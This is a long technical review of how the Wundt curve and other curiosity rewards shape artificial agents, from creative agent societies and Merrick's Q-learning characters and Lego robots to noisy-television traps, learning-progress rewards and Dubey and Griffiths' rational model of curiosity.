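Acceptable patterns became scarce as the minimum standard for avoiding a veto approached the greatest distance the toy could produce, which was low. At a standard of 3.84, only about one candidate survived every two rounds on average, and the number of rounds needed to collect 200 patterns rose steeply. Linkola and colleagues found a similar turning point when their agents searched for different colours in an image.

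The comparison with *The Digital Clockwork Muse* is indirect because the two systems differ in their pictures, memories and voting rules. No experiment in either system compared runs with and without the falling arm of the Wundt curve while keeping everything else the same.

Linkola and colleagues also suggest a design-related reason for the curve. Very familiar products offer nothing new, and very strange ones are unusable. The researchers expect that adding a measure of value to their own agents might produce something like the curve. On this view, the falling arm is a rough substitute for a test of usefulness, and an agent that could assess usefulness directly might not need it.

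### From small groups to 500 agents

Earlier simulations of this kind usually had fewer than 20 agents, and researchers often had to restrict communication before cliques appeared. In a Leiden University thesis supervised by Saunders, Motz tested whether cliques would form in a larger society without such restrictions. The simulations had 20 to 500 agents and ran for up to 5,000 steps. When an agent shared a picture, the program sent it to a fixed number of randomly chosen recipients, from 1 to 32, or to everyone.

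Motz judged the result by modularity, which measures how much more often links fall inside groups than they would by chance. A value near zero means the groups are hardly separate. Before running the simulations, Motz decided to count cliques as stable only if modularity stayed above 0.3 for at least 1,000 steps.

No configuration met it. Modularity rose to between 0.35 and 0.37 within the first 100 steps, then fell, and it settled below 0.1 after about 2,000 steps. (The thesis gives a lower figure for the populations of 500 in its discussion, where modularity never exceeds 0.25. They fail the test on either figure.)

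The network diagrams look more promising than these numbers. With 50 agents and 16 recipients per picture, three agents became hubs and remained hubs until late in the run. With 100 agents and 4 recipients, the diagram shows four separate clusters, each around a hub, even at step 4,400. Modularity in that simulation had briefly reached 0.32 and then dropped well below 0.1. The drawing program places strongly connected agents close together, which can make groups look more separate than they are. Motz relied on the numerical test rather than the diagrams.

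With 500 agents and a single recipient per picture, the network broke up into clusters of two to five agents. Much of the difference between populations may be because agents in the larger one sent each other fewer pictures, and so had fewer chances to form links. Suppose every agent shares a picture once every five steps, or 1,000 times in a full run. Each agent would then send about 40 pictures to each of the others in a population of 100 with four recipients per picture, but only about two in a population of 500 with one recipient.

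Random recipients also make lasting cliques less likely. Motz chose recipients at random to avoid building a social structure into the simulation, but as a result agents couldn't learn to send their work to those who liked it, as human artists can.

The distribution of preferences may also have mattered. Saunders and Gero got two cliques by creating two groups of agents with widely separated preferences, and contact between the groups increased when the gap was narrowed. Motz's agents had a bell-shaped distribution of preferences with no gap in the middle, so many of them could have appreciated work from both sides, and the population had no obvious place to split. Motz's result is therefore compatible with the earlier one, and suggests that the 2001 cliques depended on how Saunders and Gero had chosen the preferences.

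In one of Motz's control experiments, 20 agents had the same preferred novelty and could share every picture with the whole group. They formed a fully connected network with the lowest modularity of all, as expected if differences in taste keep agents apart. But the ordinary group of 20, whose preferences differed, was also densely connected under the same sharing rule, so those differences had a modest effect.

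The control group also had the lowest average interest, at about 0.12, compared with up to 0.17 elsewhere. This is harder to reconcile with *The Digital Clockwork Muse*, in which agents with the same preference appreciated one another's work. Perhaps agents with identical preferences make similar pictures and become used to them sooner, but Motz doesn't test this.

Interest was low in every configuration. For an agent with a preferred novelty of 0.5, novelty scores spread evenly over the whole scale would give an average interest of about 0.34. The observed averages were half of that or less, which suggests that most pictures were either too familiar or too strange for the agents that received them, but it's impossible to tell which from the averages alone. Motz reports no run in which the punishment was weaker or absent, so the effects of the rising and falling arms can't be separated.

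Computing power limited the experiments. With 500 agents, each step took 15 to 30 seconds on a powerful graphics processor, and Motz could test only one or two recipients per picture.

### Later work on robots, surprise and paintings

In later projects, Saunders gave curious agents physical bodies. Saunders, Chee and Gemeinboeck (2013), in *Evaluating Human-Robot Interaction with Embodied Creative Systems*, observed six people interacting with small mobile robots that composed and exchanged short songs. A robot that judged a song interesting tried to compose a variation, and people could join in with a three-button synthesiser. One participant worked out that the robots responded only to sequences of exactly eight notes. Some participants tried to teach the robots a tune, while another began to copy the robots' tunes.

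The robots assessed both the novelty and the value of a song, but Saunders and colleagues don't mention a Wundt curve or a penalty for very strange songs. The study shows that people can take part in a society of curious machines, but it doesn't show whether such a penalty would change how the machines behave.

*Accomplice*, by Saunders and Gemeinboeck, describes robots that moved on rails behind the walls of a gallery. Each had a camera and a motorised punch, and learned by reinforcement to capture interesting images. An image's interest combined its novelty (how much it differed from all previous images) with its surprise (how unexpected it was in a known situation). When its surroundings became too predictable, a robot could change them by punching another hole in the wall. Once the holes were large enough, the robots began to study the visitors, but soon lost interest and went back to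 the wall.

Over time the robots threatened the wall's structural integrity. That was part of the artwork, and nothing in the reward discouraged it. The broken plaster shows that a robot motivated by interest can damage its surroundings simply because damage creates something new to look at. It isn't evidence about what a complete Wundt curve would do, because the reward as Saunders and Gemeinboeck describe it has no falling arm.

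Kazjon Grace and Mary Lou Maher treat surprise differently in *Specific curiosity as a cause and consequence of transformational creativity*, which builds on Berlyne's idea of specific exploration, the search for missing information. Their model links surprise to further creative work, so an unexpected result can become a reason to investigate. With the falling arm of a Wundt curve, a sufficiently unexpected result would instead lead the agent to turn to something more familiar.

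Creative Adversarial Networks, which Ahmed Elgammal and colleagues introduced in 2017, draw on the psychology behind the Wundt curve but do not compute a hedonic function. One neural network generates images, and another, trained on paintings, estimates whether each image is art and which established style it belongs to. The generator scores better when its image passes as art but is hard to assign to any one style.

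Elgammal and colleagues cited both Berlyne and Martindale, and aimed to raise arousal potential without provoking aversion. Requiring images to resist classification by style pushes them away from the familiar, but they must also pass as art, which limits how strange they can be, like the falling arm of the Wundt curve. That limit depends on the paintings in the training data, so an image can fail simply because it looks unlike them.

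## What does the curve do for agents that learn by trial and error?

A curious design agent uses the Wundt curve to choose among pictures it has already received or made. An agent that learns by trial and error must learn which actions lead to what the curve rewards, and each action changes what it can encounter next. The curve therefore shapes the agent's policy, the rule that assigns an action to every situation. Merrick tried this with game characters in 2008 and with a Lego robot in a 2010 study. The penalty for boredom was essential to the robot, while the curve's falling arm made little measurable difference.

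### From single choices to a policy

These agents use Q-learning, a method that keeps an estimate, Q, of the total reward each action will lead to in each situation. After the agent takes action a in situation s, receives reward R and arrives in situation s′, the program makes this change:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + β[R + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

The learning rate, β, sets how far the estimate moves towards the latest result. The discount, γ, sets the weight given to later rewards. The term max Q(s′, a′) is the highest estimate for any action in the new situation. Merrick set both β and γ to 0.9 for the game characters.

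Suppose a character gets an interest reward of 0.98 for forging a weapon and nothing for the steps that lead up to it. The first weapon raises the estimated value of using the forge from 0 to 0.88. The next time the character smelts ore, the estimated value of smelting rises to 0.71, because smelting leads to the forge. On a later round, the estimated value of carrying ore to the smithy rises to 0.58. Dull actions can therefore become worthwhile because they lead to interesting ones, which never happens when an agent only picks the most interesting picture.

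According to *Achieving Creative Behavior Using Curious Learning Agents*, curiosity's role is to keep a trial-and-error learner on an interesting goal long enough to learn a policy. Habituation works against this because each repetition makes the goal more familiar. The problem is smaller if the goal is part of a longer routine, because the goal's novelty recovers while the agent does something else.

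The size of this effect can be calculated from the equations for habituation and interest. The next table shows where novelty settles if an event recurs at a regular interval. The game characters have two time constants, and the table assumes that the smaller, 3.3, applies during an event and the larger, 14.3, applies the rest of the time. The last column gives two results because the program could read the novelty score just before or just after updating it.

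| Event recurs every | Novelty before and after the event | Interest before and after the event |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 step | 0.05, 0.05 | 0.02, 0.02 |
| 2 steps | 0.26, 0.20 | 0.53, 0.26 |
| 5 steps | 0.58, 0.43 | 0.97, 0.97 |
| 10 steps | 0.79, 0.58 | 0.33, 0.96 |
| 20 steps | 0.92, 0.68 | 0.03, 0.79 |

A character that repeats one event at every step soon earns almost no reward, while one that cycles through five different events can stay close to the peak indefinitely. Events that recur only every 20 steps regain enough novelty between occurrences to return to the falling arm of the curve. The curve therefore affects how often a reinforcement learner repeats events as well as which events it chooses. A reward for novelty alone would keep rising as the interval between repeats grew, which would favour longer routines. The calculation is a simplification, because the self-organising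 map groups similar events, which then lose novelty together.

### Blacksmiths and carpenters

Merrick tested the characters in a simulated village from an online role-playing game. The village had a mine, a smithy, a forest and a carpenter's shop, and the simulation had 52 states and 24 actions. A character could walk between these places, pick up tools, mine and smelt ore, forge weapons, cut timber and make furniture. Using a tool or a machine had no effect one time in ten.

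Three kinds of character each completed 20 runs of 50,000 steps. The first received the interest reward. The second received either the interest reward or a competence reward, whichever was greater. The third, a baseline, pursued one goal at a time and earned a reward of 1 each time it achieved that goal. At each step, there was a 1 in 1,000 chance that whatever had just happened would become its new goal.

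Merrick counted a task as learned once the number of actions a character needed to repeat it became steady, with a standard deviation below two actions over the last 20 repetitions. Both kinds of curious character learned between 17 and 23 of the village's 53 possible tasks before they stopped adding new ones, compared with about five for the baseline character.

The curious characters also learned longer routines. Making a weapon takes at least five actions: mining the ore, walking to the smithy, smelting, forging and walking back. The curious characters' longest routines were significantly longer than that, which means they had combined several tasks into one cycle. The baseline character could earn reward for only one task at a time, so it had no incentive to combine them.

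Characters with identical programs also developed different occupations. One spent most of its time mining iron and forging weapons, while another cut timber and used the lathe. Small differences in what each character happened to do early on changed what was familiar to it, and so what it later found interesting. Merrick considered this useful for games because a designer could fill a village with different tradespeople without writing separate rules for each.

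These results show that a reward based on experience can teach a character many tasks that nobody specified, but they are much weaker evidence about the effect of the curve's falling arm. The baseline differed from the curious characters in several ways, most importantly in having no memory of past events apart from its current goal. Its random choice of goals also favoured the most frequent events, so it tended to keep practising the same common tasks. A character rewarded for plain novelty would have been a better comparison, but the experiment did not include one.

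Merrick preferred interest to novelty because human players cause random events, which are highly novel but teach a character little. The simulated village had no human players, and apart from any random choices by the character itself, the only randomness came from tools that sometimes failed. The experiment therefore contained hardly any of the distractions that the falling arm of the curve was meant to screen out.

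### What happened when the monsters came

In a second experiment, the village changed halfway through a run of 100,000 steps. Monsters appeared and damaged the forge and the lathe, which stopped producing weapons and furniture. A character could kill a monster by using its pick or axe nearby, and a new monster appeared after the character had moved away. The changed village offered only 12 tasks, four of which had existed before the change. Merrick therefore counted a character as having adapted only if its number of learned behaviours rose by significantly more than four.

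The curious characters learned between 7 and 12 more behaviours, including running towards monsters, killing them and running away. The baseline character learned about two more. One curious character that had worked mainly with timber and furniture switched to killing monsters and was still killing them when the run ended.

Characters that sought competence as well as interest adapted better than those that sought interest alone. The competence reward applies a second Wundt curve to learning error, which is the size of the latest change in Q. The reward peaks for tasks that the character has begun to learn but not mastered, so the character keeps practising them. In a 2007 thesis, Merrick also found that agents with the competence reward adapted faster and coped with more complex environments than agents with interest alone.

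In the monster experiment, however, Merrick also changed the interest curve for the characters with both rewards, adding an aversion to very familiar tasks. Some of their advantage could have come from that aversion instead of the competence reward.

The monsters were among the strangest things in the village when they arrived, but the falling arm of the curve did not keep the characters away from them. Characters habituate so quickly that an event needs only a couple of encounters to move from the far end of the curve to the peak. Approaching a monster was also harmless, because the simulation tracked a character's location, its inventory and the objects in view, but not health or injury. Merrick warned that the method would be a problem for enemy characters, which can die, because learning by trial and error in dangerous situations "can prove terminal".

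### A Lego crab with four sources of motivation

The 2010 study included the comparison that the village experiment lacked. Merrick built a roughly crab-shaped Lego robot with one motor for the left legs and another for the right. The robot could run each motor forwards or backwards, or stop it. Its sensors measured the motion and rotation of the motors and the tilt and acceleration of its body. The program always chose the action with the highest estimated value and never acted at random, so only the reward could make the robot try new things.

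Merrick gave this robot four value systems, the study's name for the part of the program that generates reward. Each ran five times for 4,000 steps, or about half an hour.

| Value system | What earned reward | Commonest length of a learned cycle | How the robot used its cycles |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Novelty | Observations that were rare or had not occurred recently | 3 actions | Short periods, returning up to three times |
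| Interest | Moderately novel observations, with the lowest reward for very familiar ones | 2 actions | Short periods, returning up to three times |
| Competence | Repeated observations for which the reward estimates were still improving | 2 actions | Longer periods, usually once per cycle |
| Random | Nothing in particular; the program drew a number between −1 and 1 | 1 action | Mostly held one posture for a while |

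The main measure was stability, the proportion of time the robot spent repeating a cycle of postures. All three motivated systems were significantly more stable than the random one. They did not differ significantly from one another in stability or in the number of different cycles they learned. Even the motivated robots spent more than half their time exploring instead of repeating something they had learned.

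The crab robot did not learn to walk with any of the four systems. It typically stopped one motor and moved the other back and forth, which raised and lowered the legs on one side. Some cycles were much longer, particularly with the interest reward, and had up to 106 postures. The robot generally repeated these long cycles two or three times, and they had no obvious function.

The evidence that plain novelty favours longer routines is mixed. Agents preferred three-action cycles under the novelty reward and two-action cycles under the interest reward, which fits the idea, but the very long cycles appeared mainly under the interest reward.

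### Why sensor noise did not trap the novelty seeker

Merrick notes that designers often favour rewards for interest over rewards for plain novelty in robots and other noisy applications. Sensors produce random readings that tend to be unfamiliar, so a robot that seeks novelty might waste time on them. The Wundt curve should protect against this because it lowers the reward when novelty is high. On the crab, however, the novelty reward was at least as effective as the interest reward, despite the noise.

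Merrick's explanation is that random readings do not recur consistently enough for the robot to learn to seek them. Q-learning credits a reward to the action that preceded it. If a jolt produces a strange reading just after the robot lifts a leg, the estimated value of lifting that leg goes up. The robot lifts the leg again, the strange reading does not recur, and the estimate goes down.

At the game characters' learning rate of 0.9, and with no weight given to later rewards, a single fluke reward of 1 would raise an estimate from 0 to 0.9. An ordinary reward of 0.05 on the next attempt would lower it to about 0.14, so the robot would waste one repetition. Habituation makes no difference here, because the reward drops when the fluke fails to recur.

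This explanation is plausible, but Merrick inferred it from the results and did not test it by adding or removing noise. It also applies only to noise that the robot cannot trigger. If an action, such as switching on a television tuned to static, reliably produced a new random reading, the reward would follow the action every time and the robot could learn to repeat it.

Each system was also run only five times, so a moderate advantage for either reward could easily have gone unnoticed. The two rewards also differ below the peak, where the interest curve rises in an S shape and adds a penalty for very low novelty. A closer test of the falling arm would keep the reward below the peak identical and change only the reward at high novelty.

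### The penalty for boredom

Removing the aversion to low novelty had a more obvious effect, which was that the robot never moved, because even a tiny positive reward for staying put exceeded the estimates of zero for untried actions.

Waiting longer would not have helped. If a Q-learning agent gets the same reward r at every step for staying where it is, its estimate for staying approaches r/(1 − γ). With γ at 0.9 and a reward of 0.017, which is what the game characters' curve gives a thoroughly familiar event, the estimate settles at 0.17. Any positive reward, however small, leads to a positive estimate. If the reward for staying is instead −0.1, the estimate falls towards −1. Once it drops below zero, an untried action, whose estimate is still zero, has the highest estimate, and the robot moves.

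The motionless robot also had a very high stability score, because it repeated one posture without interruption. Merrick therefore recommended judging stability together with the number and length of the cycles a robot learns.

Random exploration would also have got the robot moving. The game characters could use a curve that was positive everywhere partly because they had an exploration rate of 0.1, which usually means taking a random action one time in ten. Merrick preferred the penalty for the robot because it structured exploration according to a theory of motivation. The crab result shows that a penalty for boredom matters when the agent has no other reason to try something new.

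A simpler Lego robot, called the Ant, did learn to walk. A single motor drove all its legs, and its walk was a cycle of ten postures. The robot used a version of the competence reward with two additions. Its reward estimates started at 1 instead of 0, so untried actions initially had higher estimates than actions that had already earned little reward. It also received a negative reward for any action that left its posture unchanged. Both additions discouraged the robot from staying still, and neither penalised extreme novelty.

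The same method was less successful on the crab. Early in the run the robot explored so much that its behaviour was very unstable, and it accumulated about 600 prototypes, compared with around 300 under the other motivated systems. Merrick attributed the faster learning of those systems to their narrower focus of attention. A strong push towards new things can thus slow learning on a more complex body, which is a reason to limit novelty. However, the novelty and interest rewards both led to about 300 prototypes, so comparing them gave no sign that the falling arm of the curve provided a useful limit.

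### Avoiding boredom and avoiding anxiety

Qiong Wu and Chunyan Miao turned the two ends of the curve into general rules for curious machines, "avoidance of boredom" and "avoidance of anxiety". In Wu's classification, an agent whose reward always rises with stimulation follows only the first rule, while an agent with a Wundt curve follows both. An agent also follows both if its basic measure of stimulation is already low at both extremes, as in Yanagisawa and Honda's model, which rewards an agent for how much an observation changes its beliefs.

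The classification shows that the second rule is optional. In 2006, Ogino and colleagues built a robot that learned the names of objects from a caregiver. The robot scored each object on how rarely it had seen the object's features and on how weakly it associated those features with other names. It then multiplied the two scores and chose the object with the highest product. The robot had no penalty for too much novelty, but Wu reports that curiosity still made it learn faster.

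Another of Wu's examples concerns damage to the robot, a rare topic in this literature. In 2007, Uğur and colleagues worked with a robot that learned by physically interacting with its surroundings. Learning even simple tasks by ordinary trial and error could take so many interactions that the robot might wear out or break. They reduced the number of training examples needed by using curiosity to select the most informative ones, those close to the boundary between two categories. This robot also follows only the first rule in Wu's classification. Any protection came from learning with fewer examples, and strangeness did not make an example less attractive.

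The two rules don't specify what an agent should do when it meets something far too stimulating. In Wu's version, the agent avoids the stimulus. *From Psychological Curiosity to Artificial Curiosity* describes a different response, Berlyne's specific exploration, which reduces the discomfort. The survey combines this with the theory that curiosity depends on whether a gap in knowledge seems manageable. A gap that a person can close encourages learning, but a very large one discourages it.

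These responses would call for different rewards. When the curve falls at high novelty, a reinforcement learner gets less reward from a very novel event. To reproduce exploration that relieves discomfort, a designer would have to reward the reduction of novelty or uncertainty, so that the agent benefits from staying until the event makes sense. The ordinary curve does this only indirectly. If the agent meets the event again, habituation moves the event towards the peak of the curve, but the agent has no special incentive to seek it out.

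### Companions for students

Wu also wanted to use curiosity in educational software, in this case Virtual Singapura, a virtual world where lower-secondary pupils study how plants transport water and nutrients. More than 500 students in Singapore and 300 in Australia had used it. Researchers noticed that students often spent more time exploring the scenery than studying the material, and that weaker students working alone became confused or stuck.

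Wu proposed two kinds of artificial companion. A virtual peer learner is a background character meant to behave like a believable pupil. It studies alongside the students but does not interact with them directly. A virtual learning companion watches what a student does, looks for gaps in knowledge and asks questions about them. Wu studied the peer learner in computer simulations and the learning companion in field studies with people.

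The falling arm has a different purpose in these characters, which is to make them behave more like real pupils. A real pupil may lose interest in something that seems impossible to understand, whereas most learning programs keep trying however hard the material is. Wu argued that a more complete model of human curiosity should include this loss of interest. A character that gives up on very difficult material might learn less than one that keeps trying, but still be a more convincing classmate.

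Wu also tested curiosity in a classifier, a program that sorts examples into categories. The program assesses each example's novelty, uncertainty, conflict and surprise, and the result determines whether it adds a unit to its neural network, removes one or adjusts the existing ones. On a standard set of vehicle data, it classified 82.0% of the test examples correctly, compared with 81.0% for the best of three rival methods and 77.0% for the basic network it was built on. On a set of glass samples, it had the highest accuracy averaged across the categories, 90.8%, but two of the rivals classified more samples correctly overall.

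The classifier learns from labelled examples instead of rewards, and it was compared with other classifiers, so these figures don't show whether avoiding anxiety helps. Wu listed the effect of the Wundt curve on the performance of human-like agents as an open problem in 2015, five years after the crab study.

### A window of curiosity

*Endogenous Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Curiosity* (2026) also proposes a middle range in which exploration is most productive, a "curiosity window" between too little and too much internal incoherence. This incoherence is a property of the agent's own state, whereas the Wundt curve applies to the novelty of something the agent observes.

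The paper's curiosity score is the product of three factors, C₂ = G × B × T. G is high when the system works as an integrated whole. B reflects whether the system has several stable patterns of activity to move between, and T reflects how actively it reorganises itself. Because the factors are multiplied, a system that lacks any one of them scores close to zero. A system that jumped about at random would visit many patterns, but its low G would keep its score down.

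A product like this can create an inverted U without a separate punishment term. For example, if B stays constant while rising tension increases T from 0 to 1 and reduces G from 1 to 0 at the same rate, the product is zero at both ends and highest in the middle.

Above the upper limit of the window, exploration becomes fragmented and unproductive. The agent loses the structure that makes exploration meaningful, whether or not its surroundings are dangerous, so its state is closer to confusion than to harm avoidance. The limit depends on how the agent is organised, so the same surroundings could be manageable for one agent and overwhelming for another.

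## Is the falling arm a way of avoiding what cannot be learned?

An agent may do well to leave a very strange thing alone even when the thing is harmless, because it may learn nothing by staying. A calculus lecture is wasted on someone who already teaches the subject and will be bored, and on someone who has never seen algebra and will be confused. If the Wundt curve works this way, the falling arm keeps the agent from spending time on material it can't yet understand, rather than protecting it from danger.

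On this reading, the reward should depend on how much the agent can learn, and a novelty score is useful only to the extent that it predicts this learning. *Causality in the human niche* (2025), which looks for lessons for machine learning in human causal reasoning, makes a similar point about people. Novelty brings uncertainty, which isn't always useful, and people seem more motivated by how quickly their uncertainty falls than by the uncertainty itself.

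### The noisy television

Suppose an agent explores a building and earns a reward equal to its prediction error. At first its errors are large in every room. As it gets to know the rooms, its errors and rewards shrink, and it moves on. Then it finds a television tuned to static. Watching never makes the next frame predictable, so the reward never runs out, and the agent's best policy is to stay in front of the screen. Researchers call this the noisy-television problem.

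A robot can have the same problem without a television. Oudeyer, Kaplan and Hafner (2007), in *Intrinsic Motivation Systems for Autonomous Mental Development*, consider a robot that always picks the action with the largest expected error. It will get stuck on random noise, and on anything that is too complex for its learning program or has causes its sensors can't detect. For example, it might discover that collisions are unpredictable and keep running fast into a wall. The bounce obeys the laws of mechanics, but to predict it the robot would need exact knowledge of its own body and of the wall. This behaviour leads to no development, and they add that it can even be dangerous.

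A falling arm is a simple way to steer an agent away from static, which it cannot learn to predict. Static produces very large errors, so a designer can set the punishment threshold below them. The agent then earns little or nothing from watching the screen and goes elsewhere.

This works only if noise produces larger errors than anything worth learning, and a coin is enough to break it. Let heads count as 1 and tails as 0. A program that learns from many tosses settles on a prediction of 0.5, and is then wrong by exactly 0.5 every time. On the curve from Motz's simulation with thresholds of 0.3 and 0.7, an error of 0.5 earns 0.80, which is almost the maximum. An agent with that curve would walk away from the static and could watch coin tosses for ever. (Noise is less of a trap when the agent can't bring it about at will, which is Merrick's explanation for the crab robot's success with a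 plain novelty reward.)

### Four things to practise on

The curve can also discourage an agent from practising something it should practise. Suppose the agent can choose among four sources of input, with the invented prediction errors shown in the table before and after a fixed amount of practice. The curve's reward depends on the error before practice and uses the same thresholds of 0.3 and 0.7. Learning progress is the fall in error.

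| Source | Error before | Error after | Reward from the curve | Learning progress |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Known | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0 |
| Learnable | 0.60 | 0.35 | 0.67 | 0.25 |
| Noise | 0.90 | 0.90 | −0.09 | 0 |
| Hard but learnable | 0.90 | 0.50 | −0.09 | 0.40 |

An agent rewarded for raw error has no reason to prefer the hard source to the noise, since both score 0.90. The Wundt curve improves on this by steering the agent away from the noise and towards the learnable source. But it steers the agent equally away from the hard source, which is the one the agent could learn the most from.

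A hedonic function converts each novelty score into a single value, so two sources with the same score always get the same reward, wherever the thresholds are set. To tell them apart, the agent needs a second measurement, which it can only get by practising.

The loss may be temporary. On this curve the reward turns positive once the error drops below about 0.845, roughly a seventh of the way from 0.90 to 0.50. An agent that sometimes acts at random might get that far by accident, and with further practice its reward would rise to as much as 0.80. Practice would never reduce the error on the noise. An agent that always takes the action with the highest estimated value has no reason to go back after one negative reward.

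### A typology of curiosity rewards

The curve is one of many possible formulas for curiosity. In *What is intrinsic motivation?*, Oudeyer and Kaplan (2007) argued that psychologists' accounts of curiosity were too imprecise to build from and sometimes inconsistent. They set out a typology of rewards that a programmer could compute. Their follow-up paper, *How can we define intrinsic motivation?*, bases the typology on Berlyne's collative properties.

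In the follow-up, an activity is intrinsically motivating if its interest depends mainly on comparing pieces of information, whatever that information means. A robot's reward can depend on how well it predicted a sensor reading, but not on whether the reading is a temperature or an energy level. Looking for food to keep the body going therefore doesn't count, and neither would a reward that depended on a reading being a sign of damage. An agent driven only by curiosity in this sense can't recognise a reading as a sign of harm, so any caution about harm has to come from another part of its design.

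Oudeyer and Kaplan divide the rewards into three families. Knowledge-based rewards compare what happened with what the robot expected. Competence-based rewards compare what the robot achieved with a goal it set itself. Morphological rewards depend on patterns among the sensors at one moment, such as several of them changing together. These are the main knowledge-based formulas, where P is the estimated probability of an event, E is the prediction error, E* is a chosen level of error, and C, C₁ and C₂ are constants.

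| What the robot seeks | Reward | Where it is highest |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rare events | C × (1 − P) | Events it has seldom observed |
| Prediction error | C × E | Whatever it predicts worst, including noise |
| Intermediate novelty | C₁ × e^(−C₂(E − E*)²) | Errors close to E* |
| Learning progress | Earlier E minus present E | Errors that are falling fastest |
| Familiarity | C / E | Whatever it predicts best |

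The formula for intermediate novelty is a bell curve centred on E*, with a falling arm but no aversive region, since the exponential is always positive. With C₁ = 1, C₂ = 10 and E* = 0.5, the known source gives a reward of 0.10, the learnable source 0.90, and the noise and the hard source 0.20 each. The agent would go to the learnable source first, but it would have no reason to avoid the noise and would even prefer it to the known source.

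Oudeyer and Kaplan object that someone has to choose E* in this formula, guided only by intuition. Using a single level for everything the robot senses is especially awkward because an error that is large in one part of its experience may be ordinary in another. They consider it difficult to adjust the level automatically. Motz's rescaling by percentiles is one attempt, although it applies the same scale to every picture an agent sees.

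### How to measure learning progress

A reward for learning progress needs no preferred level of novelty. A source the agent already knows gives no reward because there is nothing left to learn, and noise gives none because practice doesn't help. Anything in between gives a reward proportional to how fast the agent's predictions improve. Plotted against difficulty, the reward will often form an inverted U, but the formula doesn't penalize high novelty. The reward can be negative when the agent's predictions get worse, regardless of how novel the input is.

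Oudeyer and Kaplan show that a robot's progress can't be measured simply by comparing its average error over the last minute with its average over the minute before. A robot that has been trying to predict the movements of a leaf in the wind can turn to a white wall and try to predict whether its colour will change. Its errors drop sharply, so it gets a large reward even though it has learned nothing. With the figures above, switching from the noise to the known source would count as progress of 0.88, more than twice what the hard source really offers.

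According to Oudeyer and Kaplan, Jürgen Schmidhuber, a computer scientist who works on artificial curiosity, proposed a first way round this in 1991. The program predicts an event, observes it, updates itself, and then predicts the same event again:

r = E − E′

E is the error on an event before the update, and E′ is the error on the same event after it. The formula only compares errors on the same event, so the leaf and the wall no longer get mixed up.

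The formula can reward a program for random events such as coin tosses. Suppose the program predicts 0.5 before a toss and the coin lands heads, so E is 0.5. A slow learner might shift its prediction to 0.51. E′ is then 0.49, and the program earns 0.01 for a toss that taught it nothing about the next one. A program that memorises each event perfectly would have an E′ of zero and earn 0.5, the most it could earn from that toss. Oudeyer and colleagues note that the method works only for slow learners, and that comparing the program just before and just after a single experience can make the method sensitive to chance.

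Their own system, Intelligent Adaptive Curiosity, averages over many experiences of the same kind. It works out for itself which experiences belong together.

1. The program stores every experience as a list of sensor readings and action settings, together with what the robot sensed next. At first they all belong to one region.
2. When a region contains too many experiences, the program splits it in two. It chooses the sensor or action setting, and the cutting point, that leave the outcomes within each half as similar as possible.
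3. Each region has its own predictor and its own list of past errors.
4. Progress in a region is the average error some time ago minus the average error now.
5. To choose an action, the robot considers several candidates, finds the region each would fall into, and takes the one whose region has shown the most recent progress. It also takes a random action from time to time.

Once the leaf and the wall are in different regions, moving from one to the other earns nothing.

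### A robot and a toy that responds to sound

Oudeyer and colleagues tested the system on a simulated two-wheeled robot in a room with a toy. At each step the robot set the speed of both wheels and the pitch of a sound, then tried to predict how far away the toy would be. Some sounds made the toy move at random. Others made it jump onto the robot, so the distance was always close to zero. A third range of sounds made the toy stand still, so the distance depended on how the robot drove. The robot had no information about these effects at the start.

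For the first 250 steps it made all kinds of sounds. It then concentrated on those that made the toy jump, the easiest case to predict. When it had little left to learn there, it switched to the sounds that stopped the toy and practised with different wheel speeds. It seldom made the sounds that set the toy moving at random.

Oudeyer and colleagues compared this robot with one that acted at random and one that sought the largest expected error. They measured how well each predicted the distance to a stationary toy, the only case with anything complicated to learn. The random robot did better at first, because a third of its actions fell in the right range while the progress-seeking robot was still exploring the easy case. After about 3,000 actions, the progress-seeking robot switched to the harder case and soon overtook it. Over 100 repetitions, it reached its final level about 2.6 times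 faster than the random robot, with a slightly smaller error. It also learned faster than the error-seeking robot, which spent time on situations where there was nothing to learn.

The same system ran on a real robot, a Sony AIBO dog, on a baby's play mat with toys to bite and bash. The robot again started with what was easy to learn, moved on to harder things, and avoided situations where it could learn nothing.

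In both cases the robot stayed away from what it couldn't learn without any penalty for novelty. The simulation doesn't show that learning progress is better than a Wundt curve, because none of the robots used a Wundt curve. A curve might have done well in that room if the randomly moving toy produced the largest errors, but the designer would have had to know roughly how large those errors were before setting the thresholds.

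### When the newest thing is the best choice

A reward for learning progress does not depend on whether what the agent learns will ever be useful. An agent could get better at many things at any moment, and most of them may never matter to it. Dubey and Griffiths raise this objection in *Reconciling Novelty and Complexity through a Rational Analysis of Curiosity* and start from usefulness instead. They work out what an ideal learner should explore and propose that human curiosity approximates it.

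Their learner is surrounded by items, some of which it will meet again. When it does, it gets a reward if it knows the right response. It hasn't time to learn them all, so it must choose what to study next. For each item, h is the number of times the learner has met it, γ (gamma) is how easy it is to learn, and c is the learner's confidence, meaning the probability that it knows the response:

c = 1 − e^(−γh)

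Confidence rises quickly with the first few exposures and then levels off. If p is the probability that the item will turn up in future, the value of everything the learner knows is the sum of p × c over all items. The best item to study is the one for which a little more exposure raises this sum the most. Differentiating with respect to h gives the gain, which Dubey and Griffiths identify with curiosity:

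Curiosity = p × γ × e^(−γh)

The derivation assumes that learning about one item teaches nothing about the others and that all items carry the same reward. How curiosity changes with h then depends on p. If past encounters don't predict future ones, p is the same for every item and curiosity is greatest when h is zero, so the learner should pick the most novel item available. If p is instead proportional to h, so that the items met most often are the most likely to return, curiosity follows h × γ × e^(−γh). This is zero for a completely new item, peaks when h = 1/γ, and then declines. At the peak, the learner's confidence is 63%, however easy or hard the item is.

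The table uses γ = 0.5. The two curiosity columns omit the constant part of p, so only the pattern within each column matters.

| Times met | Confidence | Curiosity if the past is no guide | Curiosity if frequent items return |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0% | 0.50 | 0 |
| 1 | 39% | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 63% | 0.18 | 0.37 |
| 4 | 86% | 0.07 | 0.27 |
| 8 | 98% | 0.01 | 0.07 |

Dubey and Griffiths give the example of someone who lives in San Francisco and has no interest in the weather in Kakamega, a city in Kenya. If that person takes a job in Kakamega, the weather there becomes worth knowing about, although its novelty has not changed.

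The values in the last column form an inverted U, but neither aversion nor confusion causes it. In this model, the learner always learns more from a first encounter with an item than from a later one. A brand-new item has a low value only because the learner doesn't expect to see it again. A third possible reason for a falling arm, besides danger and unlearnability, is therefore that very unfamiliar things are often irrelevant.

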